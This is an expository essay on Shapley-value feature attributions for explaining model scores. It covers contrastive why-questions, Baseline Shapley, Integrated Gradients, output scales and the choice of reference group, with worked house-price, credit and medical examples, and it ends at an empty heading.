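# Shapley values as answers to the question why one input scores higher than another

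## Scores, Shapley values and contrastive questions

A Shapley value is one participant's share of a total that several participants produced together. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published the rule for computing it in 1953 as part of the theory of cooperative games, in which players earn a joint payoff. Machine-learning researchers later used the rule to explain the output of predictive models, treating each piece of information that goes into a model as a player and the model's output as the payoff. Lenders, insurers and hospitals now use models too complicated for anyone to read, and people who receive a score often want to know why they didn't get a different one.

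A predictive model, for this purpose, is a function. It takes a list of values, called features, and returns a number, the score. If x is the list, f(x) is the score. A toy model that prices houses will serve as the example throughout. It has two features, the number of rooms and a quality grade, and its formula is

price in thousands of dollars = 10 × rooms + 20 × grade + 5 × rooms × grade.

A house with 4 rooms and grade 3 gets 40 + 60 + 60 = 160, or $160,000. The last term of the formula is an interaction, so an extra room adds more to the price of a high-grade house than to the price of a low-grade one.

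An attribution gives each feature a numerical share of the result. *The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) calls attributions additive when they and a starting value φ₀ sum to the score: f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + … + φ_M, for a model with M features. The starting value is usually the average score over some dataset or the score of a baseline input chosen by the analyst. The features' shares therefore sum to the difference f(x) − φ₀, and nobody can interpret them without knowing what φ₀ is.

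Infinitely many divisions of a score difference among the features sum to the correct total. If the difference is 60 and there are two features, their contributions could be 30 and 30, or 100 and −40. The Shapley value is a rule for choosing one division.

### Players who join in different orders

Suppose a cook, a waiter and a driver run a food stall. In an evening, the cook alone would earn $30, the waiter alone would earn $18 from selling drinks, and the driver alone would earn nothing, because there would be nothing to deliver. The cook and the waiter together would earn $72, the cook and the driver $48, the waiter and the driver $18, and all three $108. How should they divide the $108?

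One way to divide a group's takings among its members is to let them arrive one at a time and credit each with the increase in takings when they arrive. This credit depends on the order of arrival, so Shapley's rule averages it over every possible order.

| Order of arrival | Cook adds | Waiter adds | Driver adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cook, waiter, driver | 30 | 42 | 36 |
| Cook, driver, waiter | 30 | 60 | 18 |
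| Waiter, cook, driver | 54 | 18 | 36 |
| Waiter, driver, cook | 90 | 18 | 0 |
| Driver, cook, waiter | 48 | 60 | 0 |
| Driver, waiter, cook | 90 | 18 | 0 |
| Average | 57 | 36 | 15 |

The averages are the Shapley values, and they sum to $108. The driver, who earns nothing alone, still gets $15, because deliveries bring in money once there is food.

The general formula groups together the orders in which the same players have already arrived:

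φᵢ(v) = Σ [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here M is the number of players, v(S) is the payoff of a group S, and |S| is its size. The sum runs over every group S that leaves out player i, including the empty group. The first bracket is the proportion of all orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i, and the second is what i adds on joining S. When the cook arrives, the group already present is empty (weight 1/3), the waiter alone (1/6), the driver alone (1/6) or both (1/3), which gives 30/3 + 54/6 + 48/6 + 90/3 = 57, as in the table.

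The number of groups doubles with every new player. Twenty features produce more than a million groups, so analysts often estimate the values. Merrick and Taly describe a simple method of drawing random orders of the players and averaging what each player adds.

The usual defence of averaging over orders, rather than dividing the money by some other rule, is that only the Shapley value satisfies four axioms. Dummy requires that a player who adds nothing to any group receives nothing. Symmetry requires that two players receive equal shares if they add the same amount to every group that contains neither of them. Efficiency requires that the shares sum to the payoff of the full group. Linearity requires that when a game is a combination of other games, each player's share is the same combination of their shares in those games. For example, if the stall's takings are the sum of lunch and evening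 takings, each person's share of the total must equal their lunch share plus their evening share.

How much this proves depends on how much one wants linearity. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues call their version of this axiom additivity. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020), they point out that a much cruder rule satisfies the other axioms. It gives dummies nothing and splits the total equally among everyone else, so each person at the stall would get $36. It fails only when games are combined. Suppose the cook also takes $60 at lunch, with or without the others. If the three divide lunch and evening separately, the cook gets $60 + $36 = $96. If they pool the takings first, all three count as contributors and split $168 equally, so the cook gets $56. The Shapley value gives the cook $117 either way. That consistency is attractive,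 but Kumar and colleagues cite game theorists who regard the axiom as mathematically convenient but harder to justify than the others, since the sum of two games often has no clear meaning.

### From players to features

The axioms also take the payoffs as given. At the stall, someone could in principle count the takings of every group. A model's payoffs cannot be measured so directly. The house formula, for example, cannot run without the number of rooms, so the analyst has to decide what a feature's absence means.

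The popular answer comes from SHAP, a family of methods that Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017. Features in the group keep the values of the house under discussion. The remaining features take values from a dataset, and the average of the resulting scores stands for what the group achieves. Versions of SHAP differ on how to fill in the missing values when features are correlated, but a small street with independent features avoids the issue:

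| House | Rooms | Grade | Price (thousands of dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3 | 160 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 110 |
| C | 4 | 1 | 80 |
| D | 2 | 1 | 50 |

We explain house A's price by starting from the average price of 100 and fixing the house's features one at a time. Fixing the rooms at 4 raises the average to 120, the mean of 160 and 80, so rooms add 20. Fixing the grade at 3 as well gives house A's price of 160, so grade adds 40. In the opposite order, fixing the grade first raises the average to 135, the mean of 160 and 110, so grade adds 35 and rooms add the remaining 25. Averaging the two orders gives 22.5 for rooms and 37.5 for grade, which sum to 60, the difference between house A's price and the average.

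Without the interaction term, the order of the features would not matter, so there would be no need to average over orders. Kumar and colleagues work out the case of a linear model with independent features, where each Shapley value is the feature's coefficient times the difference between its value and the average. For house A, that would be 10 × (4 − 3) = 10 for rooms and 20 × (3 − 2) = 20 for grade.

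### Why P rather than Q

Philosophers and psychologists were studying why-questions well before anyone asked them about models. *Contrastive Explanation* (1990), by the philosopher of science Peter Lipton, begins with the causal view of explanation, which holds that we explain an event by giving its cause. This view usefully separates knowing that something happened from understanding why, and it allows a cause to explain an event even if nobody has yet explained the cause. But events have many causes, and most of them make poor explanations. Lipton's later paper *Making a Difference* gives the example of a fire that was caused by both oxygen and a spark, where normally only the spark explains the fire.

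His remedy was to look more closely at the question. When there is a famine in India, a peasant may blame the drought while an official of the World Health Organization blames the government's failure to store food. The two need not disagree. The peasant is explaining why there is a famine this year rather than in other years, and the official is explaining why there is one in India rather than in other countries. Both are answering contrastive questions, which have the form "why P rather than Q?" P, what happened, is called the fact, and Q, the alternative, is called the foil. A good explanation for one foil can be useless for another.

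Lipton's own account, which he called the difference model, borrows from John Stuart Mill's logic of experiments. On this account, an explanation of why P happened rather than Q must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the case of Q. In Lipton's stock example, Smith contracted paresis, a late complication of syphilis, and Jones did not. Smith's syphilis explains this contrast if only Smith had syphilis. If both men had it, Smith's syphilis still caused his paresis, but it does not explain why he rather than Jones developed paresis.

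Lipton explains why we bring in Jones even if we are really interested in Smith. We would like to compare Smith with a Smith who stayed healthy, but this imaginary Smith is too vague, because he might have escaped the disease in countless ways. Comparing Smith with Jones makes the question definite and holds fixed whatever the two men have in common, including similarities the questioner does not know about.

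One problem Lipton left open is how to explain an outcome when there are several differences, some pushing towards it and some against it. He thought this was nearly always the real situation. Two loan applicants who differ in income, debts and length of employment are an example. A Shapley attribution can serve as a rule for weighing such differences, but they are differences in a model's inputs and may not be causes in the world.

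People often leave the foil unspoken. Kahneman and Miller's *Norm Theory* (1986) gives a psychological account of where it comes from. Its central idea is that an event brings to mind similar past events and imagined alternatives, and people judge how ordinary or strange the event is against the norm these form, rather than against a ready-made expectation. On this account, someone who asks why is expressing surprise and asking about the contrast between what happened and "a more normal alternative".

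Different people bring different norms to the same event. Kahneman and Miller borrow an example from the legal philosophers Hart and Honoré, in which a man with a stomach ulcer gets indigestion after eating parsnips. His wife, who remembers many days when he had the ulcer and felt fine, blames the parsnips. His doctor compares him with other people and blames the ulcer. Kahneman and Miller add that a cause cannot be a default value of the norm, so oxygen does not explain a fire unless there was some reason to expect no oxygen.

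They also report an experiment that Dale Miller published in 1981. He asked student nurses and graduate nurses why they had gone into nursing. The students more often mentioned merits of the profession, and the graduates more often mentioned their own character. This difference disappeared when he made the comparison explicit. When he asked why they had chosen nursing rather than another profession, both groups talked mostly about nursing. When he asked why they had chosen it when most of their friends had not, both talked mostly about themselves. This is a single study, and explaining one's own career is very different from explaining a credit score, but it shows that an unstated foil can produce what looks like a dispute about causes.

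A different Miller, the computer scientist Tim Miller, brought these ideas into AI with a 2019 survey of social-science research on explanation. Kumar and colleagues quote its main finding, that people explain an event relative to some other event that did not occur. Miller states this as a universal rule, whereas Lipton says only that many why-questions are contrastive. The weaker claim is enough when someone asks why one house costs more than another, since the foil is already part of the question. Miller also found that people prefer to cite some causes over others. Suppose either of two mutations can make a beetle grow long wings, but only at certain temperatures. When people are asked why this beetle has longer wings than one whose wings did not change, they prefer to cite the temperature, which was necessary, even if they know which mutation was responsible.

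### The average as a foil

An ordinary SHAP explanation is already contrastive, with the average score, E(f(x)), as its foil. Its values sum to f(x) minus E(f(x)), so Kumar and colleagues read them as answers to the question "Why f(x) rather than E(f(x))?" In the terms of norm theory, the dataset supplies the norm. Merrick and Taly explicitly make this connection by treating the analyst's comparison scores as the normal outcomes in Kahneman and Miller's account.

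The average is a reasonable foil for someone who asks why house A is expensive for its street, although no house on the street costs 100. Kumar and colleagues base an objection on this feature of averages. For someone who asks why house A scores higher than house B, the foil is house B. This question contrasts two inputs. Rathi (2019), in *Generating Counterfactual and Contrastive Explanations using SHAP*, instead contrasts two possible outputs for a single input, computing Shapley values for each class to explain why a classifier chose class P and not class Q.

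The owner of house B wants to know why house A next door is worth $50,000 more. The houses have the same grade, and the whole difference comes from house A's two extra rooms. However, the SHAP values for house A are 22.5 for rooms and 37.5 for grade, which makes grade look like the main reason. Grade cannot explain the contrast on Lipton's difference model, and it is a default value on Kahneman and Miller's model.

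## How the gap between two scores is divided among features

To answer the owner of house B, the analyst can use house B in place of the average that SHAP uses. Let x be the input to explain, here house A, and let r be the reference it is compared with, here house B. A blended input takes the values of features that have joined the group from x and the rest from r. If rooms have joined and grade has not, the blend has house A's rooms and house B's grade, and the model can score it like any other house.

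The payoff of a group of features S is how far the score has moved from the reference:

v(S) = f(features in S from x, the rest from r) − f(r)

When S is empty, the blend is r itself and the payoff is 0. When S contains every feature, the blend is x and the payoff is the score gap, f(x) − f(r). Each order in which features join S gives a route from r to x that changes one feature at a time. The score changes along any route sum to the gap, so the Shapley values, which average each feature's changes over all routes, also sum to the gap. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) calls this method Baseline Shapley and calls the reference the "baseline". The results are pairwise attributions because they divide the gap between one pair of inputs.

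### The house example

With two features the formula is short. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, derive it from first principles as a way to explain declined credit applications, and only then show that it is a Shapley value. The share of feature 1 is

φ₁ = ½ × { [f(x₁, x₂) − f(r₁, x₂)] + [f(x₁, r₂) − f(r₁, r₂)] }

and the share of feature 2 has the same form with the roles exchanged. The first bracket is the effect of changing feature 1 while feature 2 has x's value. The second is the effect of the same change while feature 2 has the reference's value.

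Houses A and B differ only in rooms, so comparing A with house D is a better test. D is at the bottom of the street, with 2 rooms, grade 1 and a price of 50. The gap between A and D is 110, and both features contribute to it. The two blends of A and D happen to be houses on the street, though in general a blend need not exist. B has D's rooms and A's grade and costs 110, while C has A's rooms and D's grade and costs 80.

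| Order | Rooms add | Grade adds |
|---|---|---|
| Rooms, then grade | 80 − 50 = 30 | 160 − 80 = 80 |
| Grade, then rooms | 160 − 110 = 50 | 110 − 50 = 60 |
| Average | 40 | 70 |

Rooms account for $40,000 of the gap and grade for $70,000.

Changing each feature on its own and adding up the effects does not give the gap of 110 between houses A and D. Starting from D, two more rooms add 30 and two more grade points add 60, for a total of 90. Starting from A, losing the rooms lowers the score by 50 and losing the grade points lowers it by 80, for a total of 130. The totals differ from 110 because more rooms and a better grade together add 20 more than the sum of their separate effects from D. The total from D leaves out this 20, and the total from A counts it twice. The pairwise attribution gives half of it to each feature, so rooms get 30 + 10 = 40 and grade gets 60 + 10 = 70.

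The same problem arises outside machine learning, and Sun and Sundararajan (2011) worked on it before SHAP existed, in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*. In their example, a firm's spending on an imported good is the amount bought × the foreign price × the exchange rate. Between two quarters the amount goes from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the rate from 1 to 1.5, so spending rises from 4 to 90. Multiplying each change by the final values of the other two variables gives 18, 82.5 and 30, which sum to 130.5, although spending rose by only 86. The Shapley shares are about 8.6 for the amount, 62.3 for the price and 15.1 for the exchange rate, which sum to 86. Sun and Sundararajan suggest that a firm could use such shares to apportion blame or bonuses between the department that sets the amount and the one that negotiates the price.

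For three or more features, the weights are the standard Shapley weights given earlier. Nair and colleagues print the general formula with (K − |S|)! instead of the standard (K − |S| − 1)!, where K is the number of features. This looks like a misprint, since with two features the printed formula would give rooms 55, while their own two-feature formula gives 40. An exact calculation requires scoring every blend, which Nair and colleagues consider manageable for up to about 20 features.

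### What follows from the definition

A feature with the same value in both inputs receives zero, because switching it doesn't change the blend, whatever the order. Xu, Chau and Burden (2025), in *From Abstract to Actionable*, call such features dummy pairs and note that a program can skip them. If 12 of 20 features have the same value in both inputs, the program scores 256 blends instead of more than a million.

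If only one feature differs, it must receive the whole gap, since the others receive zero and the shares sum to the gap. The owner of house B can therefore see that rooms account for the whole 50, which the SHAP values obscured.

Swapping the two inputs flips the sign of each feature's share of the gap. Reversing a route from D to A gives a route from A to D with each change reversed, and reversing all the routes gives all the possible orders again. The method therefore assigns −40 to rooms and −70 to grade when explaining why house D is worth less than house A.

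A feature with the same value in both inputs gets a share of zero, but that value can still affect the shares of the features that differ. House C has two more rooms than house D, just as A has two more than B, but C's extra rooms account for only 30 because C and D both have grade 1.

### Why not subtract two SHAP explanations?

An analyst who already has SHAP values for both houses may prefer to subtract one set from the other. The average cancels out, and the differences sum to the score gap. On this street, the SHAP values for house A were 22.5 for rooms and 37.5 for grade, and those for house B were −22.5 and 32.5. Subtraction therefore attributes 45 of A's lead over B to rooms and 5 to grade, although the two houses have the same grade.

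This cannot happen in an additive model, where each feature contributes independently of the others. Each SHAP value is then the feature's contribution minus a constant, which cancels when one input's SHAP values are subtracted from the other's, leaving exactly the pairwise attribution. When features interact, subtraction can give a different result, which depends on the background, the data that stand in for missing features. The table compares A with D using three backgrounds, the first two of which consist of a single house each.

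| Background | A: rooms, grade | D: rooms, grade | A minus D: rooms, grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 room, grade 1 | 60, 65 | 15, 0 | 45, 65 |
| 10 rooms, grade 1 | −120, 110 | −120, 0 | 0, 110 |
| The whole street | 22.5, 37.5 | −17.5, −32.5 | 40, 70 |

With the ten-room house as background, the extra rooms seem to contribute nothing to the gap. Using the street as background gives the same answer as the pairwise attribution because the street's average house, with 3 rooms and grade 2, happens to be exactly halfway between A and D.

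The problem is clearer when A is compared with house C, which also has 4 rooms but has grade 1. With the one-room background, C's SHAP values are 45 for rooms and 0 for grade, so subtracting them from A's values attributes 15 of the gap of 80 to rooms and 65 to grade. The pairwise attribution is 0 to rooms and 80 to grade. The 15 reflects the fact that A's three extra rooms over the background are worth more than C's, because A has the better grade. But that compares two gaps, each measured from a one-room house that is not part of the question.

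Sun and Sundararajan object that subtraction, with zero as the common starting point, describes a change from r to zero and then from zero to x, so it doesn't reflect how the function behaves between r and x. In experiments on home prices, Xu and colleagues also found that ordinary Shapley methods often credit features that two homes share.

Despite these objections, subtraction has one advantage, which is that its results add up across intermediate inputs. For each feature, the difference between A and C plus the difference between C and D always equals the difference between A and D. Pairwise attributions lack this property. Going from D to C attributes 30 to rooms, and going from C to A attributes 80 to grade. Going through B instead attributes 50 to rooms and 60 to grade, while comparing D with A directly attributes 40 to rooms and 70 to grade.

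For a model with interactions, no method can both make attributions chain and always give zero to features that are equal in the two inputs. If attributions chain, each feature's share must be a quantity computed for x minus the same quantity computed for r. If equal features also always get zero, that quantity can depend only on the feature's own value. The score gap is then a sum of separate contributions, so the model is additive. Someone who wants one consistent set of figures for a whole street has a reason to subtract, but there seems little reason to give up the zero for equal features when comparing two particular houses.

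### Is this the only reasonable division?

At the food stall, the four axioms left only one rule. They leave many more here, because a player is either present or absent, while a feature can take values in between. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that infinitely many methods satisfy all four when features are continuous. They add two axioms:

- Affine scale invariance: the shares do not depend on a feature's units or zero point. A temperature should get the same share in Celsius as in Fahrenheit.
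- Demand monotonicity: if the score never falls when a feature rises, then raising that feature in x, with everything else fixed, must not lower its share.

They then claim that, under some technical conditions, Baseline Shapley is the only method that satisfies the whole list for every model, input and reference. Their final statement omits efficiency, which they treat as part of how the problem is framed. Efficiency is still needed, because doubling every share would not violate the other five axioms. These axioms apply to the model f itself, whereas the classical ones apply to whatever payoffs the analyst has constructed. Dummy, for instance, now requires that a feature the model never uses receives zero.

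The proof turns the comparison of two inputs into the problem of sharing a cost among people with different demands. Affine scale invariance allows the features to be shifted and flipped so that the reference is zero and no value in x is negative. Adding and subtracting a steep enough linear function then expresses the model as the difference between two functions that never decrease. By linearity, each feature's share for the model is its share for the first function minus its share for the second. Each function defines a cost-sharing problem, and Friedman and Moulin proved in 1999 that only one method, Shapley-Shubik, satisfies the axioms for such problems.

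The second step of the proof requires the model's slopes to be bounded, so the proof does not cover models built from decision trees, whose scores jump, even though Baseline Shapley is easy to compute for them. The theorem also takes the reference as given, so an analyst can use it to divide the gap between A and D but not to judge whether D was the right house to compare with.

Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn raise a more serious objection in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022). In cost sharing, serving more demand never costs less, and nobody pays a negative share. Scores can fall as well as rise, so shares of a score gap must sometimes be negative, and allowing negative shares admits methods that the cost-sharing theorems exclude from the start. Lundstrom and colleagues construct one such method, which follows a path from r to x that doubles back. It satisfies the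 usual axioms but gives some features negative shares of a score that never falls when any feature rises. Their target is a 2017 claim about a related method, Integrated Gradients, but they say the same observation invalidates uniqueness claims in Sundararajan and Najmi's paper.

Sundararajan and Najmi's proof handles falling scores by splitting the model in two, but it does not explicitly require shares to be non-negative when the score only rises. Lundstrom and colleagues repair the 2017 claim by adding such an axiom, called non-decreasing positivity. Baseline Shapley satisfies it because, when the score only rises, every step on every route adds zero or more. The objection therefore affects whether the published axioms exclude all rival methods, but not the properties of the shares.

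The split for the house formula has stronger support. Sun and Sundararajan's theorem already includes a non-negativity axiom, and it covers every function that is a sum of single-feature terms and products of distinct features, including the house formula. Within this class, only one method satisfies dummy, additivity, affine scale invariance, conditional non-negativity and anonymity (relabelling the features changes nothing). Anyone who accepts these axioms for the whole class must therefore accept the split of 40 and 70.

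### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced Integrated Gradients in 2017 for neural networks. Baseline Shapley changes each feature in a single jump. Integrated Gradients moves all the features together along the straight line from r to x, and credits each feature with the effect of its own movement along the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − rᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (r + t(x − r)) dt

The integral is the average slope of the score with respect to feature i along the line. These shares also sum to the gap. In the house example, one more room is worth 10 + 5 × grade. The grade rises evenly from 1 to 3 on the way from D to A, so it averages 2. A room is therefore worth 20 on average, and the two extra rooms get 40. One more grade point is worth 20 + 5 × rooms, which averages 35, so the two extra points get 70.

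Sun and Sundararajan prove that Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients agree exactly for the class of functions that their uniqueness theorem covers, but the methods can differ on even simple functions outside it. *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) gives formulas for one such function, in which one feature multiplies the square of another. If the last term of the house formula were 5 × rooms × grade², the gap between A and D would be 230. Baseline Shapley would give rooms 70 and grade 160, and Integrated Gradients would give them about 63 and 167.

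Suppose the analyst cuts each feature's change into many small steps and treats every step as a separate player. As the steps get smaller, the random routes from r to x stay closer to the straight line between them, and for smooth models the Shapley values approach the Integrated Gradients attributions.

Sundararajan and Najmi trace the choice between Integrated Gradients and Baseline Shapley to a single axiom. Integrated Gradients violates demand monotonicity but satisfies proportionality, which requires the shares to be proportional to the feature values when the score depends only on the sum of the features and the reference is zero. For example, if the score is (x₁ + x₂)³, the reference is zero, and the features are 5 and 1, the score is 216. Integrated Gradients divides it into 180 and 36, a ratio of 5 to 1, while Baseline Shapley divides it into 170 and 46.

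Proportionality looks attractive in that case, but less so for a model that returns the smaller of its two features. With a reference of zero and values of 5 and 1, the score is 1. Integrated Gradients gives all of it to the second feature, which is reasonable if one regards the smaller value as the bottleneck. Baseline Shapley gives each feature 0.5, since neither raises the score without the other. (Sundararajan and Najmi print 2.5 and −1.5 for Baseline Shapley, which their own definition does not produce.) If the first feature had been 0.5 instead of 5, the score would have been 0.5, and Integrated Gradients would have given all of it to the first feature. Raising this feature from 0.5 to 5 therefore doubles the score but reduces the feature's share to zero. For an explanation of why one input scores higher than another, that seems a worse fault than a ratio of 170 to 46.

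*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) reports that two groups of critics challenged the claim that the original axioms single out Integrated Gradients, finding counterexamples and faults in the proofs. In practice, the choice between Integrated Gradients and Baseline Shapley may matter less than the theory suggests. Feng and colleagues fitted neural networks to simulated data and judged the differences between the two methods "not excessively big". They recommend Baseline Shapley for tabular data because it also works for tree-based models, which lack the slopes that Integrated Gradients needs.

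### When one feature should get more than another

Sometimes people know in advance which of two features should matter more. In a credit model, a payment more than three months late should count for more than one that is a few weeks late, and an explanation that reversed the two would be hard to defend. Chen and Guo (2026) prove in *Shapley in Context* that Baseline Shapley respects such rankings. Suppose two features, α and β, start at their reference values and, whatever the other features are, switching only α to its value in x gives at least as high a score as switching only β to its value in x. Then α's share is at least as large as β's. They call this pairwise monotonicity.

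With two features, the difference between the shares is the difference between the two blends. House D with A's grade is worth 110 and house D with A's rooms is worth 80, so grade's share is 30 more than rooms' share. With more features, the difference between two shares is a weighted average of such differences, so if none of them is negative, the average isn't either.

Chen and Guo apply the method to text, where the features are phrases and the blends are sentences. One language model that sorts companies by industry gives the sentence "The company is a leading marketplace" a probability of 0.24 for technology. Inserting "AI" before "marketplace" raises it to 0.82, inserting "lending" lowers it to 0.05, and inserting both gives 0.56. The gap between the sentence with both words and the sentence with neither is 0.32, of which "AI" receives 0.545 and "lending" −0.225.

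The theorem supports inferences from the model's behaviour to the shares, but the reverse inference is unsafe. In another of Chen and Guo's examples, about Tesla, "gross margin" receives 0.12 and "earnings" 0.04, and they use the axiom to conclude that gross margin matters more to the company. But with three phrases, a larger share shows only that one phrase did better than the other on average over the blends, and the other may have done better in some of them.

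### Dollars, probabilities and log-odds

For house prices, the natural scale is dollars. But many models predict whether something will happen, and their output comes in more than one form. Internally, they often add up log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p), where p is the probability. Log-odds of 0 mean a probability of 50%. The user may see the probability, or only a yes or no based on a threshold.

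Suppose a hospital's model estimates the risk that a patient will be readmitted. The reference patient has log-odds of −2, or a risk of 12%. Another patient is older, which adds 1 to the log-odds, and has more previous admissions, which adds 3, so her log-odds are 2, or a risk of 88%. The hospital flags every patient whose risk is above 50%.

| Scale | Gap | Age | Previous admissions | Age's part of the gap |
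|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 4 | 1 | 3 | 25% |
| Probability | 0.762 | 0.150 | 0.612 | 20% |
| Flagged or not | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0% |

The inputs and the model are the same in every row, and on each scale the shares sum to the gap. Switching from dollars to thousands of dollars only rescales the shares, because Shapley values are linear. A curved transformation can also change their proportions, because it introduces interactions that the log-odds did not have.

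Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, measured how often the choice of output scale changes the sign of a feature's share or which feature is most important. They simulated a million cases from a standard statistical model with two independent, normally distributed features, and computed Shapley values against the average score. In a typical setting, where the average log-odds was 0 and the features' contributions had standard deviations of 2 and 1, switching between log-odds and probability changed the sign of a feature's share in 6.45% of cases and the most important feature in 3.53%. Between log-odds and the yes/no decision, the figures were 21.63% and 6.95%. When the features varied very little, the results for log-odds and probability almost always matched, because the curve that connects the two scales is nearly straight over a short range.

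Much of this disagreement comes from averaging. Suppose that the average log-odds are positive and a feature sits exactly at its mean. Its share is zero on the log-odds scale but positive on the probability scale, because learning its value reduces the uncertainty about the outcome, and less uncertainty raises the expected probability when most cases are already above 50%. This effect disappears with a single reference, which has no spread. If the log-odds are additive, as in the hospital example, any feature that raises a blend's log-odds also raises its probability, so no share can change sign. By Chen and Guo's theorem, the ranking of the features by share stays the same too. The sizes of the shares do change, and so does any statement such as "age accounts for a quarter of the difference". If the log-odds contain interactions, signs and rankings can change as well.

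Nair and colleagues prefer log-odds, since analysts usually fit such models on that scale and the result is likely to be simpler. Kumar and Chandran would match the scale to the use, with probability for estimating risk and the yes/no outcome for explaining a decision. They acknowledge that on the yes/no scale, a tiny change in an input near the threshold can change the shares drastically. Log-odds are convenient for the analyst, but a patient who asks why her risk is 88% and someone else's is 12% is asking about probability.

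## The view that a well-chosen reference group makes the attribution an answer

A pairwise attribution needs a reference, and the axioms do not determine which one to use. Merrick and Taly think this freedom is what makes Shapley values useful as explanations, though critics can count it as a defect because an analyst can change the explanation by changing the reference. In Merrick and Taly's view, the reference is part of the question, so the person who wants the explanation should choose it. Two references can give different attributions for the same score because they belong to different questions.

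Their example is a student whose essay gets a B+ from automatic grading software. The student probably wants to know why the essay didn't get an A−, the next grade up, so the references should be the essays that did. If the analyst used every essay in the pool, many of the references would be worse than the student's essay, and the attributions would partly explain why it got more than a C.

Merrick and Taly turn this into a procedure with three steps, which they call formulate, approximate, explain:

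- Formulate: ask a contrastive question that picks out one or more relevant references, such as the A− essays.
- Approximate: draw references from that group and compute the pairwise attribution against each, using a sample of orders if there are too many features for an exact calculation.
- Explain: summarise the resulting collection of attributions, for example by their average or by a few typical comparisons.

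Several later authors accept the basic idea. Kumar and colleagues, whose paper is mostly critical of Shapley explanations, agree that these attributions can be read as answers to "Why f(x) rather than f(r)?", with r drawn from the reference group. They add that somebody has to specify the group. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) likewise concludes that the contrastive question should determine the comparison data. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe an input for which changing the Integrated Gradients baseline from zero to the average reversed the signs of most features' attributions. They consider such dependence correct unless the researcher fails to state the baseline or presents the result as the only right one.

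### From one reference to a group

Merrick and Taly's main mathematical result, Proposition 1, connects questions about a group to the pairwise attributions. It states that the attributions against a reference distribution are the average of the pairwise attributions against its members, weighted by how common each member is. House A and its street illustrate this, with all figures in thousands of dollars:

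| House A compared with | Rooms | Grade | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| House A itself | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| House B | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| House C | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| House D | 40 | 70 | 110 |
| Average | 22.5 | 37.5 | 60 |

The averages are exactly the SHAP values for house A.

To find the payoff of any group of joined features against the whole street, the analyst blends house A with each of the four houses in turn, averages the four scores and subtracts the street's average price. Subtracting each house's price from the score of its blend and then averaging the four differences gives the same number. The group's payoff against the street is therefore the average of its four pairwise payoffs. Because this holds for every group and Shapley values are linear in the payoffs, the attributions against the street are the average of the four pairwise attributions.

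An analyst can answer a narrower question by averaging over fewer rows. House A leads the street's two low-grade houses, C and D, by 95, with 20 attributed to rooms and 75 to grade. Its lead over the two small houses, B and D, is 80, with 45 attributed to rooms and 35 to grade. Which feature matters more therefore depends on which houses the owner has in mind.

*Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (2019) proves the averaging result separately and uses it to correct DeepSHAP, a method for neural networks that had compared each input with a single reference made of average feature values. Averaging the references is a different calculation from averaging the attributions. If the references are houses B and C, their average price is 95. Comparing A with each house and averaging the attributions gives rooms 25 and grade 40, which add up to a gap of 65. The average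 of B and C is a house with 3 rooms and grade 2, which costs 100. Comparing A with this house gives rooms 22.5 and grade 37.5, which add up to a gap of 60.

Proposition 1 also explains why several established methods disagree. KernelSHAP, a widely used version of SHAP, weights references by how often they occur in the data. An older method, IME, gives equal weight to all possible feature values, however rare. Merrick and Taly show that both average the same pairwise attributions with different weights, so each method has a reference group built into it. The proposition does not cover versions of SHAP that fill in missing features by conditioning on the known ones.

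### A rejected loan applicant

Merrick and Taly tried their procedure on data from Lending Club, an online lending company. Their model uses five features to predict whether a borrower will default. They picked a high-income applicant whom the model would still reject, with a score of 0.28. They compared this applicant first with all applicants and then only with those the model would accept.

| Compared with | Average score | Recently opened accounts | Address | Credit score | Income | Debt-to-income ratio |
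|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Accepted applicants | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

Recently opened accounts contribute the most in both rows, but they make up about 70% of the gap in the first and just under half in the second. Credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio make no visible contribution until the comparison excludes the other rejected applicants. Merrick and Taly conclude that the usual attribution would mislead someone into thinking these three features had nothing to do with the rejection.

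Proposition 1 shows how the three shares disappeared. The accepted group is 20% of applicants in the table of results, although the text describes a threshold that accepts 15%. If credit score gets 0.02 against accepted applicants and about −0.005 against rejected ones, its average over all applicants is zero, because there are four times as many rejected applicants.

This is a good argument for the second row if the applicant is asking why others got loans. It is weaker evidence that changing the reference makes much practical difference, because the top two features stay in the same order and one example is not enough to tell how often a different reference would reorder them. The second row also doesn't explain why income raises the predicted risk of a borrower whom Merrick and Taly chose for having a high income. Accepted applicants might earn even more, or income's effect in the model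 might depend on other features, and the attribution alone is not enough to tell which.

The reference makes a larger difference in a medical example. In *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021) explained the score that a model predicting death within fifteen years gave a 74-year-old man. When he is compared with everyone in the data, his age and sex dominate the explanation. Against other older men, sex drops out, age matters less and his physical activity matters much more, because he is more active than most men his age. An epidemiologist would rarely compare him with the general population, so the second explanation is probably more useful.

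Chen and colleagues also tested this numerically. They replaced the features that each explanation ranked highest with the average values for older men and recorded how the model's output changed. Attributions that used older men as the reference group predicted these changes better, but the test favours them because its replacement values also come from older men. The test confirms that these attributions fit the question about older men. The case for asking that question still rests on what epidemiologists want to know.

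### When the average hides the answer

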